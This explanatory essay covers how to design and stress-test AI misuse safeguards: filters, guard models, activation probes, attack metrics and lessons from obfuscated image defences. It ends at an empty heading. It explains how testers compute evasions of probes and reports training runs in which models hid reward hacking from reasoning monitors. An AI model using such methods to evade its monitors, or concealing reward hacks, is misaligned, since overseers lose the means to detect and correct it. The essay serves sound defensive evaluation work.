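# Designing AI safeguards so that they can be stress-tested

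## What a safeguard is and what a stress test can show

An AI safeguard is any mechanism meant to stop an AI system from giving harmful help or taking harmful actions. Companies usually put several safeguards around each language model they offer. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what advanced models can do and how well their safeguards prevent misuse. AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* define misuse safeguards as technical measures that prevent users from eliciting harmful information or actions.

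A stress test is a deliberate attempt to make a safeguard fail. The people or programs that carry it out are called a red team. Some safeguards are much easier to stress-test than others, and this has little to do with how strong they are. A safeguard may survive a test because it works, or because the red team had no good way to attack it. Anyone deciding whether to release a model needs to tell these cases apart, which is a reason for designers to care about testability as well as strength and cost.

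### The main kinds of safeguard

In refusal training, the developer adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it declines harmful requests and still answers harmless ones. A well-trained model declines to explain how to tamper with voting machines, an example from *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025). But trained models still answer some requests they should refuse and refuse some they should answer.

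A filter checks text before it reaches the model, or checks the answer before it reaches the user. The simplest filter is a word list. A homework app for children might reject any question that mentions explosives, and an airline's chatbot might delete anything that looks like a credit card number from its answers. Word lists can easily block harmless text, such as a question about how to kill a frozen program.

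A guard model handles that question better because it can use the whole sentence. It is a separate language model trained to classify prompts or answers as allowed or not under a written policy. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes one that checks only prompts. For answers, *SalamahBench* (2026) distinguishes guard models that classify the complete answer from those that classify each token (a word or piece of a word) as it appears.

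A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes on the way to each token, rather than its text. The model has already done that computation, so running a probe takes little extra compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) contrasts this with the compute needed for a second language model to process the full output. Suppose a user of a coding assistant starts with an ordinary debugging question and drifts towards asking for malware. A probe like the one in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) scores every token for harm as the conversation goes on. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents software that lets a probe abort the request before the next token.

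Filters, guard models and probes are monitors. They check a model's inputs, outputs or internal states and flag what looks harmful. Other safeguards are rules enforced in code. For example, an email assistant may be free to draft any message, but the program around it won't send mail to an address outside the user's contacts until the user clicks to confirm. No wording in an incoming email can change that rule, because the model doesn't enforce it. Such rules help against prompt injection, where instructions hidden in material a model reads make it act against its user. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user is the attacker and tries to get the model to break its developer's rules.

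### Threat models and the two rates

A test needs a threat model, which is a statement of who the attacker is, what they want and what they can do. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) divides a threat model into criteria for success, a range of harmful goals, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's resources and information. For example, the attacker in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) is a user who can send up to ten prompts per harmful goal and read the replies, but can't see the model's weights or the developer's instructions to it. An attempt succeeds only if the reply is an instance of the harmful behaviour, not just a discussion of it.

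The main result of a stress test is usually the attack success rate, which is the share of either attack attempts or harmful goals that get past a safeguard. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a study counting goals may treat a goal as met if any one of many attempts works. In one published comparison, an attack method scored 89% based on the best of 392 responses per goal, while another scored 31% based on a single response. With a 1% chance per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%, so the comparison provides little evidence about which method is better.

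Grading errors can also distort the measured attack success rate. In a worked example from the same paper, an automatic grader is right 80% of the time on each of two systems whose true attack success rate is 50%. The measured rate is 60% for one system, because the grader counts more failed attacks as successes than the reverse, and 46% for the other, because it does the opposite. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) notes that getting past a filter isn't a successful attack by itself, since the model still has to produce something harmful.

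An attack success rate is hard to interpret without the false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that a safeguard blocks. Suppose a tester sends 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones to each of two filters. The first filter blocks everything, so its attack success rate is 0% and its false refusal rate is 100%. The second lets through 10 of the harmful requests and blocks 5 of the harmless ones, so its rates are 10% and 5%. The first filter would look better to someone who saw only the attack success rates, even though it makes the system unusable.

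Real guard models differ almost as much. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that LlamaGuard-7B let through 88.1% of harmful prompts and blocked 0.4% of harmless ones, while Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B let through 12.5% and blocked 25.7%. Because most traffic is harmless, even a small false refusal rate blocks many harmless requests. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, out of 100,000 requests the careful filter above stops 90 harmful ones and blocks 4,995 harmless ones.

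### Static tests and adaptive attacks

A static test uses a fixed list of known attacks. It takes little effort to run, and different teams can repeat it exactly. An adaptive attack is designed or optimised against the particular safeguard being tested.

Bayoumi and colleagues ran a static test and an adaptive test on two small models with downloadable weights, using 300 harmful goals from HarmBench, a public benchmark. The static test used one prewritten prompt per goal. In the adaptive test, a second language model had up to ten attempts per goal and could revise its prompt after each failure. They tested a "self-reminder" (a note telling the model to decline harmful requests), "spotlighting" (marking the user's message as data rather than instructions), and a layered safeguard that combines the two and has the model review its own answer before release.

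| Safeguard | Qwen2.5-7B: attack success, static → adaptive | Llama-3.1-8B: attack success, static → adaptive | False refusals, Qwen / Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% → 74.3% | 21.7% → 47.7% | 9.6% / 8.0% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% → 60.3% | 8.0% → 16.3% | 10.8% / 22.8% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% → 56.7% | 7.0% → 31.3% | 12.4% / 13.6% |
| Layered | 9.7% → 45.0% | 4.0% → 11.7% | 19.6% / 25.6% |

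On Llama the static test couldn't separate the self-reminder from spotlighting, yet the adaptive attack beat spotlighting almost twice as often. The last column complicates the choice, since the self-reminder also blocked more harmless prompts on that model. (Those prompts come from a benchmark whose harmless questions deliberately resemble harmful ones, so ordinary users would meet fewer refusals.)

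Adaptation accounts for less of the rise than the name suggests. In a sample of 100 goals, the attacker beat the layered safeguard on Qwen for 48 goals when it could read the replies and 41 when it could not, a difference that could be due to chance. The static test succeeded on 11 of the same goals. If all goals were equally hard, ten independent tries with a 9.7% chance each would succeed at least once about 64% of the time, so repetition alone could produce a gap of this size. The higher figure is still the more useful one, because real attackers do try again. But ten attempts by a small attacker model are a fairly mild test, and Bayoumi and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds.

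Another problem with static lists is that developers can train on them. The ten guard models in the 2025 guardrail evaluation made errors on 8.9% to 27.8% of prompts from a standard public benchmark, but on more than 84% of some subtler kinds of attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) likewise reports that defences with near-zero attack success on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break.

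### Three levels of access

Security researchers find the word "adaptive" slightly odd. As *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on machine-learning systems, notes, their field assumes by default that attackers know the defence, and the survey calls those who don't "naïve". How much an attacker or tester can see comes in three levels:

- Black-box access means seeing only outputs, as an ordinary user does.
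- Grey-box access adds some internals, such as the score a guard model assigns to a prompt.
- White-box access means seeing everything, including weights and gradients. A gradient shows how small changes to an input would raise or lower the safeguard's score, so a search can follow it instead of guessing.

The US standards agency, NIST (2025), also counts attackers who receive confidence scores as black-box. For language models, a stricter definition that excludes these attackers seems more useful, because users normally see a refusal and no score, and scores make it much easier to search for a successful attack. NIST concedes that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions, but they are useful for testing how a system holds up against the worst-case attacker and whether a proposed fix works. Researchers in this field have repeatedly published defences that they had tested only against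 weak attackers, and that stronger attacks then broke.

### What a failed attack shows

One successful attack proves that a safeguard has a weakness, but a failed attack proves much less. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) argues that observation can show that a computer system is insecure, but never that it is secure, because the attack that works may not have happened yet. Herley has used a six-character lowercase password at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident, but that doesn't make the password secure. Limiting a security claim makes it testable. A developer can't confirm that a filter will hold forever, but can check whether it holds against ten skilled testers with forty hours each.

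A failed attack is some evidence that a safeguard has no serious weakness, and the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the test was to find one. Say a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a safeguard has a serious weakness, and hires a red team that would find such a weakness 90% of the time. If the team finds nothing, the probability of a weakness falls to about 9% (0.05 ÷ 0.55). If the team would find it only 10% of the time, the probability falls only to about 47% (0.45 ÷ 0.95), although the reported result, that no attack succeeded, would be the same.

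Making a safeguard testable means raising that detection rate. One way a test can fall short is that the search gets no useful feedback. If a near miss and a hopeless attempt produce the same refusal, testers can't tell which ideas to pursue. A testable safeguard therefore lets an attack search make progress, through a gradient, a score or some other signal that one attempt came closer than the last. If the search improves for a while and then stalls without success, the stall is better evidence that the safeguard is strong than a run of identical refusals, provided the signal isn't misleading. Replies alone may be a poor signal, since the attacker in the Qwen experiment gained little from reading them.

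Testers can also aim at the wrong part of a safeguard, so they need to know which components it has and what each should catch. Bayoumi and colleagues first built their layered safeguard with a classifier that decided which prompts needed protection. The classifier let 116 of the 300 harmful goals through with no protection, and those 116 accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. The team couldn't have learned this from the overall attack success rate, which was 26.3% on Qwen in the static test. They found it because they knew how the components fitted together, and they removed the classifier.

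The remaining requirement is that qualified testers can reach the safeguard. If an outer filter blocks every prompt, failed attacks provide no evidence about the probe behind it. Outside testers also need the developer to give them access.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Each of these properties could help an attacker as well as a tester, and people disagree about how much secrecy that justifies. The classic case for openness comes from military ciphers. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for ciphers. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) translates the second rule as requiring that a system not depend on secrecy and that an enemy be able to steal it without causing trouble. In its modern form, Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is known. An army can quickly replace a captured key, but not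 a whole cipher. The opposite approach, relying on attackers not knowing how a system works, is called security through obscurity.

In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Shannon stated the principle as an assumption that "the enemy knows the system being used". He called this pessimistic but realistic in the long run, because a user must expect the enemy to find out eventually. He also thought it wasn't enough for a cipher to resist the standard methods of codebreaking, the equivalent of passing a static test, because some ciphers built to do so had later been broken by new ones. He described the contest as a two-move game in which the designer picks a cipher and the codebreaker, knowing the choice, picks the attack. Safeguards on language models often have no obvious equivalent of the key, so the principle doesn't automatically apply to them.

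### A full test in five steps

UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, combines most of these pieces into a five-step procedure. A developer whose policy forbids using its model for cyberattacks first turns that policy into a requirement that its safeguards prevent users from carrying out such attacks with the model, and specifies which attackers it has in mind. Second, it lists its safeguards, including those that keep dangerous users out and those that keep the other safeguards working over time. Third, it gathers evidence from red-teaming, static tests and automated attacks, with third parties producing some of it or checking it. Fourth, it plans regular retesting, because new jailbreaks keep appearing. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that its safeguards meet the requirement and will continue to meet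 it. AISI also sees value in letting third parties criticise that justification and in publishing a redacted version.

The last step needs a threshold for "enough". AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a follow-up with outside research groups, proposes basing it on effort. A red team estimates how much work an attacker would need to evade the safeguards, and a risk model uses that to estimate how much real-world misuse the safeguards would deter. This fits Herley's asymmetry well, because a claim about hours of work is bounded. The decision also depends heavily on the quality of the red team. If testers were slow because they lacked access or a usable signal, their hours will overstate what a better-equipped attacker would need.

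## Monitors that can be tested by following a gradient

A gradient gives an attack search more information than the score alone. For a monitor that scores inputs, the gradient lists how fast the score rises when each number in the input increases slightly and the others stay fixed. A tester who wants the monitor to miss something changes the input in the direction that lowers the score fastest, recalculates the gradient and repeats.

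Consider a detector that reads a single number x and gives it the score

s(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−4(x − 0.5))).

The detector blocks any input that scores 0.5 or more, which happens when x is 0.5 or more. A harmful input at x = 0.7 scores 0.69, so the detector blocks it. The gradient of the score s with respect to x is 4 × s × (1 − s), or about 0.86 at that point, so lowering x by 0.01 lowers the score by a little under 0.01.

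The tester also needs a limit on how far the input may move, because an input that changes too much may no longer be harmful. Suppose any input within 0.25 of the starting point is still harmful. The tester repeatedly lowers x by a tenth of the gradient, which takes x from 0.70 to 0.61 and then to 0.52. The third step would overshoot the limit, so the tester stops at x = 0.45, where the score is 0.45 and the input gets through. This is the detector's worst case within the limit, because lowering x always lowers the score. With a limit of 0.1, the worst case would have been x = 0.60, which scores 0.60, and the tester would have shown that the detector catches this input anywhere within the limit.

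If the detector rounds its score to 0 or 1, it makes exactly the same decisions, but the score is flat on both sides of 0.5. For an input that scored 0.7 before rounding, the gradient is now zero, so the search cannot start. An input that scored 0.45 still gets through. If the tester reported only that a gradient search had failed, the rounded detector would look stronger than the smooth one.

If an input were a single number, the tester could try every value, but real inputs are far too large for that. A picture in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, consists of 3,072 numbers. Without a gradient, a tester would have to change each number separately and check the score each time to learn what one gradient calculation provides. If the score were rounded, most of those checks would show no change.

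On large inputs, a search can also stall before it reaches the worst case. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines a classifier's robust accuracy as the share of test inputs it classifies correctly under every permitted change. Nobody can calculate this exactly for a large network, so researchers attack the classifier and treat the accuracy that remains as an upper bound. If a search defeats the classifier on 40 of 100 images, its robust accuracy is at most 60%, and a better search might lower that bound.

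### Image defences that hid their gradients

The main lessons about gradients come from image classifiers. Researchers had found that changes too small to see could make a classifier mislabel a picture, and by 2018 they were publishing many defences. Iterative gradient attacks had become the standard test, and some new defences appeared to withstand them.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine of these defences, all from papers accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and all claimed to be robust even to attackers with white-box access. It left out two defences with mathematical proofs and one that claimed only black-box security. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, which misled the search without removing the weakness. New attacks that recovered a usable gradient defeated six of the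 seven completely and the seventh partially.

The gradients went wrong in three ways:

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or incorrect, often because the defence includes a step like the rounding in the toy detector.
- **Stochastic gradients** come from defences that use randomness. A gradient calculated for one random draw can be a poor guide to the next.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from very long chains of computation. If each of twenty steps halves the gradient, about a millionth of it is left at the end.

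Thermometer encoding shatters the gradient by replacing each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. In the original tests, a classifier with this encoding kept 50% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 0% under the same limit on changes to the image.

The encoding also weakened adversarial training, a method that works. In adversarial training, developers attack a classifier during training and teach it to classify the attacked images correctly. A classifier that combined this with the encoding had a reported accuracy of 80% under attack, but the new attack cut that to 30%, compared with 47% for adversarial training alone. Athalye and colleagues explain that the combined classifier had been trained against a comparatively weak attack and couldn't adapt to a stronger one. So a safeguard that is hard to attack can also be hard to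 improve, because its developers train it on the failures they can find.

A defence that randomly resized and padded each image kept 32.8% accuracy under its authors' strongest attack. They dismissed a more thorough attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack and reduced accuracy to zero, even when they counted a success only if the classifier was wrong on all ten random draws. They also reduced the accuracy of PixelDefend, which used an image-generating model to clean up each picture first, from 46% to 9%. Their attack on Defense-GAN, a similar method, was only partly successful, working 45% of the time.

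The count of seven failed defences is slightly too high, because one was a detection method whose developers said they hadn't meant it as a defence. The two methods that held up, both forms of adversarial training, kept 47% and 15% accuracy, the second when attackers could change the input only half as much. Both figures are low next to a claim of 80%, but they were about right.

### Five warning signs

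Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest a gradient search isn't working properly:

- An attack that takes one step does better than an attack that takes many.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on how much it may change the image still fails on some images.
- Random guessing finds successful changes where the gradient search finds none.
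- Raising the limit on changes doesn't raise the success rate.

In each case, an attack that should be stronger does no better than a weaker one. The rounded toy detector would show all of these signs except the one about single steps, since single-step and multi-step attacks fail equally against it. The thermometer paper's own results included a warning sign. Attack images made for a different classifier reduced accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack reduced it only to 80%.

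However, the absence of all five signs doesn't prove that a test is sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, observed that researchers had begun to treat this absence as proof that a defence's robustness was real. They showed that the signs miss some cases of obfuscation, which matters particularly for defences that inject random noise. Athalye and colleagues had warned that their list might be incomplete.

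They also argue that making each attack slower adds no robustness, so they count a defence that takes one second to defeat and one that takes ten as equally robust. This seems to conflict with AISI's proposal to measure safeguards by the effort an attacker needs, but hours of skilled work are a different obstacle from seconds of computer time. The work of getting around an obfuscated gradient may also need doing only once, because later attackers can reuse a published method. An estimate of effort should therefore include what later attackers would need, as well as what the first one needed.

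### A leaderboard that excluded hard-to-test defences

Croce and colleagues turned these lessons into entry rules for RobustBench, a public leaderboard of image classifiers that they launched in 2020. It had more than 120 evaluations by the following year. Every entry faced the same sequence of four attacks, called AutoAttack, three of which follow gradients and one of which doesn't use them.

A uniform test only works on classifiers that all respond to it, so Croce and colleagues accepted only those that met three conditions:

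| Condition for entry | Reason |
|---|---|
| The gradient is generally not zero | Gradient attacks fail without it, and attacks that do without gradients perform less well |
| The same input always gives the same result | Randomness makes the gradient noisy, and the usual remedy of averaging over many draws isn't always enough |
| The classifier doesn't run an optimisation procedure on each input | Calculating a gradient through such a procedure is very difficult or very expensive |

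These correspond closely to the three kinds of obfuscated gradient. Croce and colleagues wrote that most defences that broke the rules only made attacks harder to run, without adding much robustness. (They exempted defences that come with a mathematical guarantee from that judgement.)

The rule against zero gradients probably kept out few good defences, as Croce and colleagues knew of no competitive defence that relied on them alone. The rule against randomness had a clearer drawback. Croce and colleagues acknowledged that randomness can improve robustness and can support certificates, which are proofs that no permitted change to an image will alter its classification. A certificate is stronger evidence than a failed attack, and the rule excluded some methods that could provide one. They kept the restrictions because they preferred trustworthy scores to an open competition, but they conceded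 that the restrictions might bias the leaderboard and promised to lift them once a reliable standard test existed for the excluded types of defence.

That was a sensible choice for a leaderboard, but the argument is weaker for a company with one safeguard. It doesn't need a test that works on 120 different systems, and it can pay for one tailored to its own. If it has good reason to use randomness, it should probably do so and budget for the extra testing.

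The rules didn't guarantee accurate scores either. One classifier that met all three conditions had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%, but AutoAttack reduced it to 18.5%. The attack that ignores gradients accounted for more than ten points of the drop, which is one of the five warning signs. When Croce and colleagues ran that attack from 30 starting points instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.4%. They then added an automatic warning for any entry where the attack without gradients lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the other three attacks.

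Defenses continued to improve within these limits. In 2021 the best CIFAR-10 entry kept about 66.6% accuracy under attack, compared with 47% for adversarial training in the 2018 study, which had almost the same limit on changes. Extra training data helped, and the leading entries were still variants of adversarial training.

### How a probe works

Probes are probably the closest modern equivalent of those classifiers among safeguards for language models. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the linear probes in Anthropic's second generation of classifiers. After each token t, the probe calculates

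p = σ(w · a + b).

Here a is the list of activations at that token, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, sums the results, then adds b. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns the total, called a logit, into a score between 0 and 1. The toy detector is a linear probe with a single activation, a weight of 4 and a constant of −2.

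Suppose a probe reads three activations, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4, with weights of 2, −1 and 0.5 and a constant of −0.5. The logit is 1.2 − 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.7, and the score is about 0.67. A developer who blocks requests that score above 0.5 would block this one.

A tester with white-box access can calculate a good deal from this:

- The gradient with respect to the activations is p × (1 − p) × w, here about 0.44, −0.22 and 0.11. The first activation therefore affects the score most.
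- The smallest change in the activations that would bring the request down to the threshold is the logit divided by the length of w. That is 0.7 ÷ 2.29, or about 0.31. Repeating this for every blocked request would show which ones the probe only just caught.
- By continuing the calculation backwards through the language model's layers, the tester can find how the score depends on the numbers that represent each token of the prompt.

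The distance of 0.31 is exact only for activations, and it doesn't establish that any prompt would produce the altered values. Prompts consist of whole tokens, which can't change by a few hundredths as a pixel can, so the gradient is a less precise guide for changing a prompt.

Even a smooth probe can have a gradient that is too small to use. The gradient of the score is p × (1 − p) × w. At a logit of 10, the score p is 0.99995, so p × (1 − p) is about 0.00005, and a search using the score would barely move on the requests that the probe flags most confidently. The gradient of the logit is always w, so developers can easily avoid the problem by giving testers the logit as well as the final score.

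### Training and combining token scores

A real probe produces a score at every token, and its designers have to decide how to combine these scores. Cunningham and colleagues train theirs on logits averaged over 16 consecutive tokens. Suppose one token has a logit of 8 and the other 15 each have −2. Alone, the first token would score 0.9997, but the average logit is about −1.4, which gives a score of 0.20. Averaging therefore prevents one odd token from blocking a harmless answer.

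Cunningham and colleagues also had to deal with labels that cover a whole conversation. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless question and only one becomes harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 throughout the shared opening, because half of the examples carry the harmful label. They instead gave more weight in training to tokens that the probe already scores as harmful. The probe can then keep its score low until something harmful appears, and training heavily penalizes a single confident false alarm in a harmless conversation. Fewer attacks succeeded when they used both methods than when they used either alone. The weighting should also help testers, because a score that rises where the harm begins is easier to interpret.

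*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* examines how probes perform on very long prompts. A simple linear probe averages its logits over all tokens. If 100 of 900,000 tokens are harmful and have a logit of 10, and the rest have a logit of −1, the average is still about −1.0 and the probe does not flag the prompt. In Google DeepMind's tests, a probe of this type missed 99% of attacks in long prompts. The researchers therefore built probes that use the highest-scoring token or the highest-scoring short stretch of tokens.

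Taking a maximum can instead cause false alarms, because each of a million tokens is another chance to trigger one. A probe that used a maximum caught every long attack in the test but blocked 82% of harmless long prompts.

How a probe combines its token scores also affects the gradient. When it averages them over 900,000 tokens, each token receives a tiny share of the gradient. When it takes the maximum, the highest-scoring token receives the whole gradient, so a tester can see how to lower that score but learns nothing about the token that would then score highest. The designers chose these methods for accuracy, and testers may need a smoother version of the same probe to search effectively.

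### What probes cost and how well they perform

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, about 21,000 times as many. The Gemini researchers likewise estimate that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model classifier.

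They trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, and compared the probes with the same model used as a classifier. The last column covers requests that another language model had rewritten to disguise them.

| Monitor | Harmless coding requests blocked | Short attacks missed | Attacks in long prompts missed | Attacks over several turns missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
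|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 1.1% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring stretch | 0.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Probe designed by automated search | 0.1% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 32.1% | 11.3% | 27.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 0.3% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

The better probes perform similarly to the language model on short attacks and miss fewer attacks in long prompts. They do worse when an attack is disguised or develops over several turns, partly because the researchers set the thresholds to protect ordinary users, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. Another linear probe, which used a running average, missed only 14% of the disguised attacks but blocked 75% of harmless conversations about security.

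In a cascade, the probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. When the probe passed on about 8% of requests, the cascade had a lower overall error than either monitor alone, although the uncertainty ranges were wide. These results informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

Anthropic's probe had a lower attack success rate, about 1.4%, on a different problem, detecting requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human red-teaming, with the threshold set so that it refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. A separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 had a similar attack success rate. They also ran a cascade on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month. Out of every 100,000 exchanges,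 the probe sent about 5,500 to a second classifier, and the system flagged about 50 for refusal.

The 1.4% and 42.5% aren't comparable. Anthropic counted an attack as successful only if the model gave a sufficiently detailed harmful answer and the probe never flagged it, while Google measured whether the probe recognised the request. The subjects and prompts also differed.

More importantly, neither figure comes from a search that followed the probe's gradient. Anthropic used a static test. Google calls its disguised attacks "adaptive red teaming", but the final set used one rewrite per request, after a more complicated method with repeated feedback proved no better. The Gemini researchers write that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. The published rates describe how these probes handle prompts that people and language models wrote. They don't measure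 the worst case, although probes are among the few language-model safeguards for which a developer could search for it directly.

Such a search also needs a correct definition of success, because a gradient search would exploit a mistake in the definition as readily as other automated searches do. When the Gemini researchers used an automated program to improve their attack prompts, it sometimes produced prompts so long that they crashed the servers, because it counted a missing answer as a successful attack. The researchers changed the rule to count a missing answer as a failure.

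### Training a model against its monitor

The same gradient that helps a tester can weaken the monitor if a developer uses it in training. A tester uses it to change the input while the model stays fixed, whereas a developer uses it to change the model's weights. If low probe scores are part of the training goal, following the gradient adjusts the weights so that the activations look harmless to the probe.

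Training a model against a probe could make the model behave better, or it could change only what the probe measures. A linear probe on one layer measures a single direction in a space that may have thousands of dimensions. Training could shift the activations along that direction while the harmful behaviour continues to depend on other directions. The probe's weights would be unchanged and its scores would look excellent. *RL-Obfuscation* (2025) investigates whether language models can learn to evade such monitors, and reports training that lowered the scores of a fixed probe.

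The risk would remain without the gradient because of reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards or penalises a model's attempts and adjusts its weights to make the rewarded ones more likely. Any monitor that produces a score can supply the reward, including one that only reads text.

Google described an accidental example in October 2026. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that a penalty for reward hacking, or taking shortcuts that earn a good grade without doing the task properly, was mistakenly applied to the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The penalty was based on text, and no gradient passed through a probe, but training still put pressure on the model to change the evidence that a monitor would read.

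Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that wasn't part of any production model. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

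If those features track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 by the end, and the number of silent ones rose from 11 to about 46. Someone who only counted suspicious words would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause, although the evidence is limited and comes from one developer.

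OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* examined a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning, and found that including it in the training reward could produce more capable and better aligned agents under light optimisation. How much a model can be trained against a monitor before the monitor's scores stop being informative probably depends on both the monitor and the model.

Google has responded by not penalising what its models write in their reasoning. Developers could similarly keep at least one probe out of training and use it only for testing. They would also have to avoid using that probe's results to choose which model to release. If a developer trains ten versions of a model and releases the one that sets off the fewest alarms, it has selected against the probe without calculating a gradient.

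## Safeguards that read text, where gradients help little

Guard models and many other filters that read text are neural networks, so a tester with white-box access can calculate gradients for them as well. But these gradients are hard to use, as with probes, because text can't change by very small amounts. A writer can replace "kill" with "stop", for example, though there is no word a hundredth of the way from one to the other.

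Suppose, for simplicity, that a guard model represents each token by one number instead of a long list. It gives a prompt a score of 0.90, and the token that matters most has the number 0.70. The gradient correctly shows that a lower number would reduce the score, and at 0.60 the score would be 0.40. But no token has the number 0.60. The closest one below it has 0.45, and substituting that token raises the score to 0.95, so following the gradient makes the prompt easier to catch.

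An attacker also can't try every combination of tokens, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens. *The Attacker Moves Second* notes that one well-known gradient method makes 256,000 queries (512 at each of 500 steps) to find a single string of that length. The paper calls current gradient attacks on language models unreliable and uses them against only one of the 12 defences it tests. The attack on that defence succeeded 96% of the time, so gradients still help in some cases.

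### No limit on inputs and no formula for harm

A better search method wouldn't solve the whole problem, because testers also need to say what they are searching for. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, express a model's worst case at an input x as

δ*(x) = max d(f(x), f(x′)), over all x′ in C(x).

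Here f is the model, C(x) is the set of permitted changes to x, and d measures how much the output changes. For an image classifier, C(x) might contain every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most 8 out of 255, and d is 1 if the label changes and 0 if it doesn't. An attack gives a lower bound on δ*, and a certificate gives an upper bound.

Neither C nor d has an obvious equivalent for a chatbot. Image researchers limit pixel changes because turning a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog is not an interesting way to change the label. A chatbot should never give instructions for a weapon, whatever the prompt looks like, so testers normally permit every input. This also removes one of the five warning signs from image research, that an attack with no limit still fails. Schwinn and colleagues point out that automated attacks on language models often fail without any limit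 unless people do considerable manual work. A tester therefore can't tell from a failure whether the search is faulty.

As for d, no formula measures how harmful a reply is. Early studies checked replies for set refusal phrases, so an attack could count as successful merely because none appeared. Some attacks are instead designed to make the model begin its answer by agreeing to help. Both criteria are easy to calculate, but a model can meet them by agreeing to help and then writing nonsense.

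### Two proposals for a stuck field

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the problems in attacking and defending language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the earlier image problems, which were still mostly unsolved after a decade.

They note that even "any input that leads to harmful content" is too broad a definition of an attack, because it includes asking a model to repeat a harmful passage that the user supplied, which gains the user nothing. They see little hope of defences with a mathematical basis, since nobody can prove that a model resists all attacks without first defining an attack. Developers instead train on known attacks, add classifiers or alter inputs at random, but nobody can calculate how much security these methods provide. Their main concerns about evaluation are unreliable judges and commercial models that change without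 notice.

Schwinn and colleagues largely agree with this diagnosis, and propose that researchers break the problem into smaller parts that they can measure. For example, they suggest testing each type of harm separately. Some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a safety failure, although some developers never trained their models to refuse it. Suppose a benchmark has 80 requests about weapons and 20 about copyrighted text. One model refuses all the weapons requests and answers all the copyright requests, so its attack success rate is 20%. Another answers 10 weapons requests and 5 copyright requests, so its rate is 15%. The second model looks safer, even though it is the only one that helps with weapons.

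They also want more work on open models, which other researchers can test again, and less emphasis on setting records against commercial ones.

With simpler objectives, researchers may make progress on something that matters little. A guard model could become very good at resisting small spelling changes while anyone who rephrased a request still got past it. Schwinn and colleagues accept that comprehensive tests remain necessary and present the narrower ones as a complement. The narrower tests seem most useful to developers for comparing versions of a safeguard, where a consistent measure matters more than a complete one. To decide whether to release a model, developers still need a test that lets attackers use any method.

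### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

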